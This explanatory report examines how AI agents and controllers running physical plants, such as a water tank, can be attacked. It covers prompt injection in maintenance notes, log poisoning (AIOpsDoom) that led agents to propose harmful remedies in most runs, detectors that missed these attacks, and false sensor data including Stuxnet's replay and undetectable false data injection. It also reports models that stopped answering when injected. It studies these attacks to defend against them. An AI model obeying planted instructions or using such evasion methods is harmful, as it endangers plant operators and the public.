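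At the tank, an attacker gets another attempt with each new maintenance note. The owner can limit how many notes one login may file and have someone review any that contain instructions to the agent. The owner can't limit attempts this way on an email account that accepts messages from anyone.

Results also depend on the environment the model works in. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded across 129 test scenarios.

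None of these tests involved a plant. Gray Swan's attacks in OpenAI's card had goals such as data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. A model trained to resist malicious requests for bank transfers might still accept a request to raise the water level, because that looks like normal work for a tank controller. An owner therefore needs tests that use the plant's own notes, tools and commands. Until those tests are done, the 2.0% figure is better read as a sign of progress than as an estimate of the tank's risk.

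### Training the model to ignore hidden orders

Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the material it reads. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injections that work. On the company's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. These tests also use GPT-Red, so they may favour a model that trained against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

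Training has made models more resistant to adaptive attackers, who adjust each attempt to the model's responses, but some attacks still succeed. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with additional safeguards. In the table above, only 0.5% of single attempts from a fixed collection succeeded against the same model. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

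Developers can also add warnings to the prompt, which costs less than training. In the sorting task, an instruction to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. The notes used in those attacks were not adapted to the warning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two similar defences: using special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

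### Filtering text before the model reads it

A classifier is a separate model that flags or removes suspected instructions in incoming text. It can stop an injection before it reaches the agent's context, and it works with any agent. For the tank, it might catch a note that addresses the agent directly or tells it to disregard the operator.

Injected instructions are hard to detect in maintenance notes because the notes are full of legitimate instructions, such as a request to check a seal before restarting the pump. A classifier strict enough to catch a malicious order that sounds like ordinary maintenance would also hold back useful notes. Wen and colleagues list both false alarms and evasion as weaknesses of existing detectors.

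Adaptive attackers have also done well against these filters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises earlier work in which such attackers defeated all eight indirect-injection defences tested. It also summarises attacks that evaded detectors which check a model's internals for signs that it has drifted from its task.

For images, the filter can find text and paint over it. This stopped all 5,400 attacks in the sorting task, but that task never required the robot to read anything. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two driving scenes, one where a car should ignore a billboard that tells it to turn right and one where it should obey a "Road Closed" sign. The unprotected model obeyed the billboard and ignored the road sign. Painting over all text would remove the billboard's instruction, but it would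 also remove the road sign's warning.

Masking only certain keywords keeps useful signs readable, but Ling and colleagues found that it left more attacks working than masking all text, since a sign can avoid the listed words. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test their mask against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would look for lettering that the planner can read but the text detector misses.

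### Planning only from trusted instructions

The third approach limits what untrusted text can influence. In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the work and can call tools, while a second model without tool access reads the untrusted material. Only structured summaries that pass a policy check return to the planner. Microsoft's FIDES, described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block actions that untrusted content should not cause.

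AGENTSYS, designed by Wen and colleagues, gives each tool call to a separate worker agent with its own context. The main agent never receives the raw text, only values that ordinary software has checked against a format fixed in advance. On AgentDojo, this isolation alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%, and further checks lowered it to 0.78%. On a second benchmark, the rate was 4.25%. The agents completed 64.36% of their normal tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% completed by undefended agents.

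Wen and colleagues report that the design also resisted adaptive attackers. Its record is better than that of the prompt warnings and filters, but the results come from the designers' own tests, and some attacks still succeeded, so isolation is not a complete barrier. Stricter designs fix the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, which limits its ability to respond to what it finds.

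At the tank, a worker could read each maintenance note and return only the date, the component and any measured sensor error in metres. The main agent would never see the order to hold 3.1 m, because the worker would have no field to put it in. If the owner added a free-text field for remarks, the order could reach the main agent again.

The false sensor-test record fits the form, so the main agent would still raise the setpoint to 2.7 m. Separating instructions from data cannot stop this attack, because the false record is data. The plausible but false diagnoses that attackers can plant in logs are also data.

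## False entries in the logs and metrics an AI operator reads

An outsider without access to a log can still plant a false diagnosis in it. Pasquini and colleagues automated this attack as AIOpsDoom and built a defence against it, AIOpsShield, presenting both at USENIX Security 2026. The names come from AIOps, the use of AI to run computer systems. The agents in their tests repaired websites rather than physical equipment, but they worked from alerts, logs and measurements, much as the tank's agent does.

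### How a failed request becomes a diagnosis

A website usually logs the address when someone requests a page that doesn't exist, and often logs the username when someone tries to log in under an unknown name. Engineers need these details to find faults, but *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that recording them verbatim also passes the sender's words to every program that reads the log.

AIOpsDoom crawls the site to list the public pages and forms that accept input. It then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in one field after another, and requests pages that do not exist. The attacker cannot see the logs to check which requests worked. Every 100 requests produced about 75 records containing the text on one test site, but only five or six on another. The attack still succeeded in 92% of runs on the second site.

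The planted text combines a plausible cause of the errors with a matching remedy. In one run, the stated cause of the failed requests was an outdated web server, and the remedy was an upgrade from a source that the attacker controlled.

The failed requests also triggered the agent's investigation, because in the tests more than 100 errors within 60 seconds raised an alert. The agent read the metrics and then the logs, where it found the errors and the planted explanation for them. It accepted the explanation and proposed the attacker's remedy. It also looked up the server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the repair would have seen a false diagnosis that contained accurate, specific details.

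The attacker had caused real errors, so the error count that raised the alert was accurate. A monitor that checked for false measurements would have found nothing wrong.

### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent frameworks, which let a model plan and call tools. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash also supervises the workflow and takes account of past failures. Each framework ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1.

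The attacker wanted the agent to propose one of three harmful remedies: adding an untrusted source of software, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. This made 36 combinations, which the researchers ran five times each. A separate model judged whether the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no errors.

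The attack succeeded in 162 of 180 runs, or 90%. Adding up the detailed results in the extended version of the paper by Pasquini and colleagues gives this breakdown:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The most resistant agent, Flash with GPT-4.1, proposed the harmful remedy in 37 of 45 runs (82.2%). The hotel site was the hardest target because the attacker's text could reach the agent only inside recorded web addresses, where the encoding garbled it. The format of a field can therefore weaken an attack, but Flash with GPT-4.1 still failed in 9 of 15 runs on the hotel site. It also proposed the harmful remedy in 11 of 15 runs when it was started by a schedule instead of an alert.

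The design favoured the attacker in two ways. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had no true diagnosis to find instead of the false one. A run also counted as a success once the agent proposed the harmful remedy, even though an engineer might have rejected it.

### Why a diagnosis worked where an order failed

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues attached a harmful remedy to ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They delivered these in the same way to ReAct with GPT-4o on the social network, where the false diagnosis had worked in all 15 runs. None of the phrases worked. The agent flagged the entries as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored them in 42.9% and ran out of steps in 3.6%. These percentages correspond to 15, 12 and 1 of 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should give 30. The two missing runs would not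 change the results much.

Pasquini and colleagues think the standard phrases failed because developers train models to resist them. A false diagnosis doesn't change the agent's task, and it offers an answer that takes less work than a full investigation. They call the technique adversarial reward-hacking because AI agents tend to exploit shortcuts that score well without doing the intended job. Plausibility may not explain the whole difference, because the false diagnoses were also tailored to each application, while the ten phrases came from public sources.

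Three injection detectors did little better than the agents. Pasquini and colleagues ran each one on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a research tool, caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini argue that the detectors missed false diagnoses because their developers trained them on attacks that look too different, not because the detectors are broken.

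The log format can also hide an attack from detectors. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted 32 malicious entries in realistic cloud logs. Google's detector missed all of them, while Microsoft's detector and an open-source one caught one each. The detectors recognised the same text once Shah removed the timestamps, service names and other log formatting. A detector that performs well on isolated sentences may therefore perform badly on the tank's alarm log.

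### Tests on newer models

No published test appears to have run AIOpsDoom against models newer than GPT-4.1, so the 90% figure applies to models from 2024 and 2025. Shah's April 2026 experiment is the closest substitute. Eight models investigated faults in cloud systems and could issue repair commands, which the test software intercepted. Each malicious entry contained a command, often presented as the documented fix for an error. The table gives the share of 160 runs in which a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

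| Model | Agent may make repairs | Agent may only report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

More plausible entries worked better here too. GPT-4o always rejected an entry marked as a system override and always followed one that cited an invented procedure number, in five attempts with each.

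Sonnet's 0% covers only planted commands. In 31 of the 160 runs, it issued some other dangerous command. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted entries probably influenced it in ways the attacker had not specified. Opus issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on malicious ones (15.6%). An agent can do damage without any attacker if it treats old repair notes as current instructions. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not validate the patterns, so these smaller figures are approximate.

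Telling the agent only to report its findings stopped nearly all planted commands except on Llama, but the report can still mislead its readers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on security logs in which each malicious entry also contained text meant to hide the attack. Orders to ignore instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so in 68% of cases. When the model wrote summaries, a forged end to the log followed by a verdict of "harmless" made it omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. The strictest of three defences lowered this to 38%.

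None of the summaries in that 96% had an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that checked only for the label would have missed them all. The logs were synthetic and the model is small and old, but the result matters for any plant where operators read an AI's summary of the alarm log, because they have no way to notice an alarm that the summary leaves out.

Newer models have done better in related tests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 hidden instructions that people had placed in GitHub projects and replayed them once on each of five models. Three Claude 5.5 models and GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed 8, including one disguised as an official procedure. In general agent tasks, *AgentDyn* (2026) found that attacks tailored to the situation succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude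 Sonnet 4.5.

Neither test used telemetry or a diagnosis task, where the model's job includes accepting explanations from the log. AIOpsDoom would probably succeed less often against current models than it did against GPT-4.1, but how much less often is unknown. The owner also has to check which model the plant runs, since a small, fast one may be the most vulnerable.

A model that resists an injection may also fail to do its task. In the GitHub test, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 returned none in 16. If a plant's agent reacted the same way, an attacker could stop it from working by planting text that it refuses to process. The tank could tolerate this because the PLC would keep holding the last setpoint.

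### Replacing an outsider's text with neutral labels

AIOpsShield removes the attacker's text before the agent reads it, so it does not have to recognise an attack. It relies on three features of website telemetry: an application produces a limited set of entry types, most entries have a regular structure, and an agent rarely needs an outsider's exact words to find a fault.

To set up the software, the owner runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and malformed requests against their own system, with a harmless, unique marker in place of the attacker's text. The software then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded versions of it. An outsider can write to any field that contains the marker.

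The next step is to build a template for each affected type of entry that separates the fixed wording from the variable fields. For data with a strict structure, ordinary software derives the template. For looser text, a language model writes a matching rule, and the software tests the rule on several versions of the entry filled with random characters. If the rule fails, the model tries again. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person also check the rules, because automatic tests cannot cover every input.

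During operation, AIOpsShield compares incoming entries with the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User 12". The same text always receives the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one user failed to log in 200 times or 200 users failed once each. Human operators can still read the original log.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks, none succeeded. The test was somewhat circular, because the defence used the same crawler and malformed requests as the attack to search for exposed fields. The attack was therefore unlikely to reach a field that the defence had missed, though a different attacker might.

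Masking barely changed the agent's success rate in a small test with no attack under way. Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 diagnosis and repair tasks three times each with and without AIOpsShield, and succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with it and 18 of 36 without it. The test could easily have missed a real drop in performance, since the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrongly configured port, and diagnosing or fixing them doesn't seem to require text from an outsider.

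Any field that the setup misses reaches the agent unmasked. Owners know their own software and can add inputs that the crawler overlooked, but they would need to repeat the search after each update because new features can bring new fields. Some entries may have no regular structure for a template to match. AIOpsShield also does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the agent's tools or its other sources of information.

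### The tank's alarm log and maintenance notes

Suppose the tank's alarm log also records failed logins to the web form where contractors file their notes, including the user name typed. The inventory of inputs, which listed the alarm log as writable only after a break-in, would then be wrong. Marker tracing would expose the mistake. Working on a test copy of the system, the owner types a unique made-up word into every field of the web form and its login page, then searches for it in everything the agent reads. If the word appears in an alarm, anyone who can open the login page can write to the alarm log.

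Masking the user name would block this route without any drawback. Even without masking, an outsider would struggle to use it, because a planted diagnosis works best when it matches the alert, and failed logins have little to do with the water level.

A large customer working with a contractor could create a better match. If the customer draws more than the pump's maximum of 0.05 m³/s, the level falls and sets off a genuine alarm. The contractor has already filed the false sensor-test record, so the agent has a real shortage and a simple explanation for it, which is that the tank has been holding less water than anyone thought. Raising the setpoint to 2.7 m then looks like the obvious fix.

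How far masking can help depends on what the agent needs from each field:

| Field | Who supplies it | What the agent would lose if the field were masked |
|---|---|---|
| User name in a failed-login alarm | Anyone who can open the login page | Nothing useful |
| Contractor's name in a note | Contractor | Little, since each contractor keeps a distinct label |
| Component, chosen from a menu | Contractor | Which part the note concerns |
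| Remarks in a note | Contractor | The contractor's findings |
| Measured sensor error | Contractor | The ability to correct for a faulty sensor |
| Level reading | Level sensor | The state of the tank |

The menu field needs no masking, but masking the remarks could remove information the agent needs. For example, a contractor might write that the inlet valve sticks when the pump runs above half speed, which would explain a slow rise in the level. An agent reading website logs rarely needs text written by outsiders, so the small loss in performance that Pasquini and colleagues measured does not apply to maintenance notes.

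If the agent has to read the remarks, the owner can limit what it does with them. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making a model cite the specific fields that support its judgment when it calls an entry harmless. The tank's agent could likewise cite the entries behind each setpoint it proposes, and ordinary software could send the proposal to an operator whenever those entries include a contractor's note. The operator would then need to confirm the sensor test with someone other than the contractor.

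Another option is to restrict the remedies. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system in which software translates a model's recommendation into a command from an approved list and never runs the model's own text. According to the paper, a wrong remedy is especially harmful in OT, where the target is physical equipment. An approved list would keep the tank's agent from doing anything unusual, but it would have to include setpoint changes, so the agent could still change the setpoint to 2.7 m.

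Records of the agent's work can at least help investigators afterwards. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnosis process split into four logged stages, so investigators can find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there with a correction. At the tank, they could use such a record to trace the 2.7 m setpoint back to the false note.

### False counts and readings

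False metrics can mislead an agent even when they contain no text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends software libraries based on how often they have worked. An attacker reports false failures for secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Labeling the counts as untrusted cannot help, because the agent needs them to choose.

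The same work suggests comparing the events that clients sent with those that the central system received, which can reveal tampering in transit. It also suggests checking whether one source accounts for most of a count, such as 90% of one tool's failures. If the tank's agent counted fault reports about the level sensor, this check would catch nine out of ten coming from a single login. An attacker with several logins could evade it by spreading the reports among them.

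A single sensor reading has no pattern of sources to examine. If the level sensor reports 1.5 m when the true level is 2.0 m, replacing the number with a placeholder such as "Level 12" would keep the false value from the PLC, but the PLC needs a number to compare with the setpoint. A defence can therefore only check the reading against other evidence about the water in the tank.

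## False sensor readings and what they make a controller do

An attacker who can alter a sensor reading can move the equipment without sending a command, because the controller acts on the reported value. How far the equipment moves, and whether anyone could notice, depends on how the false values change over time and which other sensors the attacker can alter.

### Bias, drift, frozen values and replay

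The tank's reported level is the true level plus noise plus the attacker's addition. Control engineers write the same relationship for any set of sensors as:

y = Cx + v + a

Here *x* is the state, meaning the true physical quantities, and *C* converts that state into what perfect sensors would show. The noise is *v*, and the attacker's addition is *a*, which is zero in normal operation. With several sensors, *y*, *v* and *a* are lists with one entry per sensor, and *C* is a matrix with one row per sensor. The tank's level sensor reports metres of water, so its *C* is 1. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would measure the same state in kilopascals, so its *C* would be about 9.8 kilopascals per metre.

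A constant bias adds the same amount to every reading. The sensor that reads half a metre too low, which makes the PLC hold the tank at 2.5 m, has a bias of −0.5 m. The water takes at least 167 seconds to rise to that level, after which the readings look normal again. The only trace is the initial drop in the reported level from 2.0 m to 1.5 m. A real fall of 0.5 m in the ten seconds between readings would be impossible, because the tank loses only 0.02 m in that time with the pump off and demand at its usual rate.

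A larger bias in the level reading does more harm. With a bias of −0.8 m, the water reaches the float switch, and with a bias of +2.0 m, the PLC lets the tank run empty.

An attacker can avoid the sudden drop by spreading the same −0.5 m over an hour. Each reading shifts by a further 1.4 mm, about a seventh of the noise, and the PLC corrects for the shift as it accumulates. The reported level stays near 2.0 m while the true level climbs to 2.5 m, and the pump delivers only about 7% more than customers draw. Over the hour, the flow meters would record a surplus of 5 cubic metres with no matching rise in the reported level, but a monitor could miss this if the meters are inaccurate or if it compares only a few readings at a time.

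If the level reading freezes, the PLC can no longer respond to changes in the actual water level. A reading stuck at 1.5 m keeps the pump at full speed until the float switch stops it. If the reading sticks at 2.0 m, the PLC calculates no error and leaves the pump at its present speed, so the water level depends on demand. If customers halve their use, the water rises by 1 mm a second and reaches the float switch in about 13 minutes.

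Frozen values are easy to recognise when a sensor's readings normally scatter by a centimetre. In a replay attack, the attacker avoids leaving this clue by recording the sensor during normal operation and playing the readings back with their real noise. The attacker may also send harmful commands directly to the pump during the replay.

### Stuxnet's 21-second recording

Stuxnet, the malware built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used replay without any AI, years before language models were connected to control systems. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, took its code apart and compared it with the plant's design. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two separate attacks.

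The earlier Stuxnet attack targeted a system that protected the plant when centrifuges broke down, which happened often. The system used some valves to isolate broken centrifuges and others to release excess gas pressure. Stuxnet infected the system's controllers, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and played them back in a loop while it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The plant's own program kept running on the false values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The control-room screens and any software alarms also received the recorded values.

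Separate pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves, so the replay alone would not have kept those valves shut. Langner believes, but is not certain, that Stuxnet overwrote the pressure sensors' calibration so that every pressure registered as normal. In the measurement equation, this amounts to replacing *C* so that the reading no longer depends on the state.

A later version of Stuxnet, from 2009, sped up the centrifuge rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a standstill before bringing them back up. Langner found that the replay did not also conceal this attack, although many accounts say it did. Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, so the stored speed stopped updating, and any display that read it would have shown the last normal value. That frozen reading would have looked plausible because rotor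 speed is normally constant.

The amount of damage Stuxnet caused is unclear, partly because nobody has published how many controllers it infected. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, including building a working centrifuge mock-up that ran on real uranium gas. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could skip most of that work.

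The operators' screens, the software alarms and the protection system all got their values from controllers the attacker had compromised, so their agreement did not show that the values were correct. An AI controller or monitor connected to the same source would have received the same recording. Langner thinks staff could eventually have noticed the rotor attack by ear if they had taken off their protective headsets, since the sound of 164 centrifuges slowing down did not pass through a controller.

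### False positions at sea

An attacker can falsify a satellite navigation reading by radio, without breaking into any system. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of very weak satellite signals. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* distinguishes jamming, which drowns those signals in noise, from spoofing, which imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. Attackers often combine the two. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming makes the receiver lose the true signals, and when it searches for new ones it locks on to the stronger false ones. As with the board under the tank's level sensor, signing the reading would not help, because the reading is already false when the receiver produces it.

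In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia was crossing the Red Sea when its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south and began moving in a new direction. According to Down To Earth, the crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground, causing millions of dollars in damage and requiring a salvage operation that took more than five weeks. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to satellite-navigation interference and puts their combined cost at close to $100 million.

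Simple software could have rejected the false position, because a ship cannot jump hundreds of miles, just as the tank cannot lose half a metre of water in ten seconds. The crew would still have needed another way to find the ship's true position.

A smaller, steadier offset would be harder to notice. An autopilot that receives a position 500 m too far east will hold the ship 500 m west of its route, for the same reason that the PLC holds the tank at 2.5 m. Faragher mentions unconfirmed speculation that Iran has used spoofing to make crews believe they were outside its waters when they had entered them.

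Many ships affected by GPS interference are not the intended target. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 incidents on 655 vessels, each typically lasting three to four hours. Militaries were trying to divert drones and missiles, and the merchant ships were within range. Ships also broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, so one vessel's false reading becomes a false input for others.

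The problem extends beyond that war. In January 2026, GPS interference affected ships approaching the Port of Long Beach, according to Haley and Goward's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (2026). A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 spoofing hot spots, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a report from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

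These accounts matter for AI-enabled vehicles because a learned navigator would receive the same false position as the crew, though none of them attributes the navigation errors to an AI. Drones are similarly exposed. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a hardware experiment in which a drone behaved unsafely under a sensor attack but stayed safe with an added filter designed on the assumption that no onboard sensor was trustworthy.

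### False readings that agree with one another

An attacker who alters several sensor readings together can evade a monitor that compares them. Suppose the tank had two level sensors, reading 2.01 m and 1.99 m. The best estimate of the level is their average, 2.00 m, and each reading differs from it by 0.01 m, which is called the residual. If an attacker lowers only the first reading by half a metre, the average becomes 1.75 m and each residual grows to 0.24 m. If the attacker lowers both by half a metre, the average becomes 1.50 m and the residuals stay at 0.01 m, just as they would if the tank held less water.

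Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Grid operators estimate quantities such as the voltage angle at each junction from a large number of meters. The proof writes the measurements as *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *H* plays the part of *C* and *e* is the noise. The estimate of the state gives more weight to more accurate meters:

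x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

*W* contains the weights, and the superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The operators' software then calculates the overall size of the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, and flags a possible bad measurement if that size exceeds a threshold.

The attacker picks a false change in the state, *c*, and works out how every meter would respond if that change were real. The answer is *Hc*, so the attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is:

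(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

This holds because (HᵀWH)⁻¹ cancels the HᵀWH that now appears beside *c*. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two *Hc* terms cancel, leaving the original residual, including the noise. Readings that would have passed the test without the attack therefore still pass at any threshold, and the estimate is wrong by exactly the amount the attacker chose.

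The tank's actual sensors give three measurements of two unknown flows. One meter measures the inflow, another measures the outflow, and the level sensor gives the change in stored water, which is the rise in the reported level each second times the floor area. That change should equal the inflow minus the outflow. In the table, the attacker has frozen the level reading at 1.5 m, so the pump is running at full speed. All flows are in cubic metres per second, without noise.

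| Measurement | Accurate readings | Level frozen | Level frozen and outlet reading raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Outflow | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Change in stored water | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). In the last column, the attacker has added 0.03 of false demand, so *c* = (0, 0.03) and *Hc* = (0, 0.03, −0.03), which exactly matches the changes to the three measurements. A monitor would calculate that customers are drawing water as fast as the pump can deliver it, which would also explain the pump's full speed, while the true level rises by 3 mm a second.

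A constant bias takes even less work. If an attacker subtracts 0.5 m from every level reading, the rate of change is wrong only at the first biased reading. After that, the three measurements agree without any change to the flow meters.

### How much the attacker has to know and control

Liu and colleagues also showed that, with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always create some undetectable false reading. For the tank, *m* − *n* is 1, so controlling any two of the three measurements is enough.

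The largest simulated grid had 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so an attacker who controls any 823 meters is guaranteed to be able to construct an undetectable attack. An attacker who can choose which meters to alter needs far fewer. Four were enough to introduce some error in each of the five grids tested, because each junction connects to only a few others and a false change there disturbs only a few meters. Giving one particular quantity a chosen false value took at most 27 meters in the largest grid. An attacker with a random 30% of the meters could construct an undetectable attack about 60% of the time in the largest grid and 10% of the time in the next largest.

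The attacker must also know *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Liu and colleagues note that the current version is normally available only inside guarded control centres. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) relaxes this requirement by estimating the necessary relationships from recorded measurements. Keeping *H* secret would barely protect the tank, because there *H* contains only the fact that stored water equals inflow minus outflow.

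An attacker who can't reach enough meters for an exact match can still add errors small enough to stay within the alarm's tolerance for noise. Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the estimate has an upper limit, which depends on the grid and that tolerance.

All these results come from simulations with a simplified, linear model of the grid. Liu and colleagues caution that the attack may have limited effect on large grids, where that model is inaccurate, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. However, the nonlinearity of real grids does not protect them by itself. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, built false readings that obey the nonlinear power-flow equations and showed that residual tests may fail to distinguish them from normal data.

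### How learned controllers respond to false readings

False readings also mislead controllers that don't use machine learning. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulated a building's heating and cooling for 24 hours under a standard model predictive controller, which chooses commands by forecasting their effects with a model of the process. The controller worked well until the attacker falsified room temperature readings, and then power use strayed far from the plan.

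Even in a conventional controller, the way the calculations are arranged can change the effect of a false sensor reading. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulated four connected tanks with a false reading on one sensor starting at 125 seconds. Rearranging the controller's calculations reduced the attack's effect on one of its two outputs but slightly increased it on the other.

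A learned controller can respond unevenly to small changes in a sensor reading. Suppose the tank's PLC increases the pump flow by 0.001 cubic metres a second for each centimetre that the level is low. Within the pump's limits, a one-centimetre error in the reading then changes the flow by the same amount at any level. A neural network might barely adjust the pump for that error at 2.0 m but adjust it sharply at 2.3 m, especially if its training data included few readings near 2.3 m. An attacker can search for the levels where the response is steep. *ARB4WM* (2026) cites earlier attacks that acted only at selected moments and still degraded a learned controller's behaviour over a long period.

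A controller's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. *Neural-ESO* (2026) tested different limits on this constant for the learned part of a controller. Without any attack, the average tracking error was 0.37 cm at a limit of 1.0. The error rose to 1.43 cm at 2.0, where the controller overreacted to noise, and to 2.73 cm at 0.2, because the learned part could no longer respond enough to be useful. A limit of 0.5 worked best in conditions outside the training data, so a designer has to give up some everyday accuracy for a steadier response to unfamiliar inputs.

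Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, deliberately changed the sensor readings sent to controllers that had learned to drive simulated cars and fly simulated drones within safety limits. The attacker never saw the controller's internals and had only 20 recordings of it or a similar controller working safely, plus a simulator of the task. Fan and colleagues used these to train a stand-in controller, a model of how the vehicle moves, and a score for how far a situation departs from safe behaviour. At each step, the attack looked for a small change to the readings that would lead the stand-in towards a high score, then fed the changed readings to the real controller.

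The attack made only small changes to sensor readings. The limit on each change, in the reading's own units, was 0.05 to 0.20 in most of the car and drone tasks and 0.003 to 0.007 in a road-driving simulator. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and limit, the attack caused more safety violations than any other attack with the same information. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the controller's internal estimates of reward and danger. Fan and colleagues also ran the attack against a physical mobile robot. The attacker had to read and alter every sensor value at every step, which at the tank would require control of the plant network.

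Their main comparison was between attacks on learned controllers, so it doesn't show how a conventional controller would have fared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compares the two, but under random noise and disturbances instead of an attack. A conventional controller called LQI tracked its target best, while TD3, one of the learned controllers, gave the smoothest commands with the least control effort. Tracking error grew by a similar amount, 7.6% to 10.5%, for the conventional and learned controllers. Learned controllers therefore don't always give more erratic commands, but random noise seldom produces the readings an attacker looks for, where a small change in the reading causes a large change in the command.

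How a controller learns also affects its resistance to attack. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune conventional controllers and then attacked them. In one of the four combinations of controller and training method, two of the reward schemes led to fast learning but notably weaker resilience.

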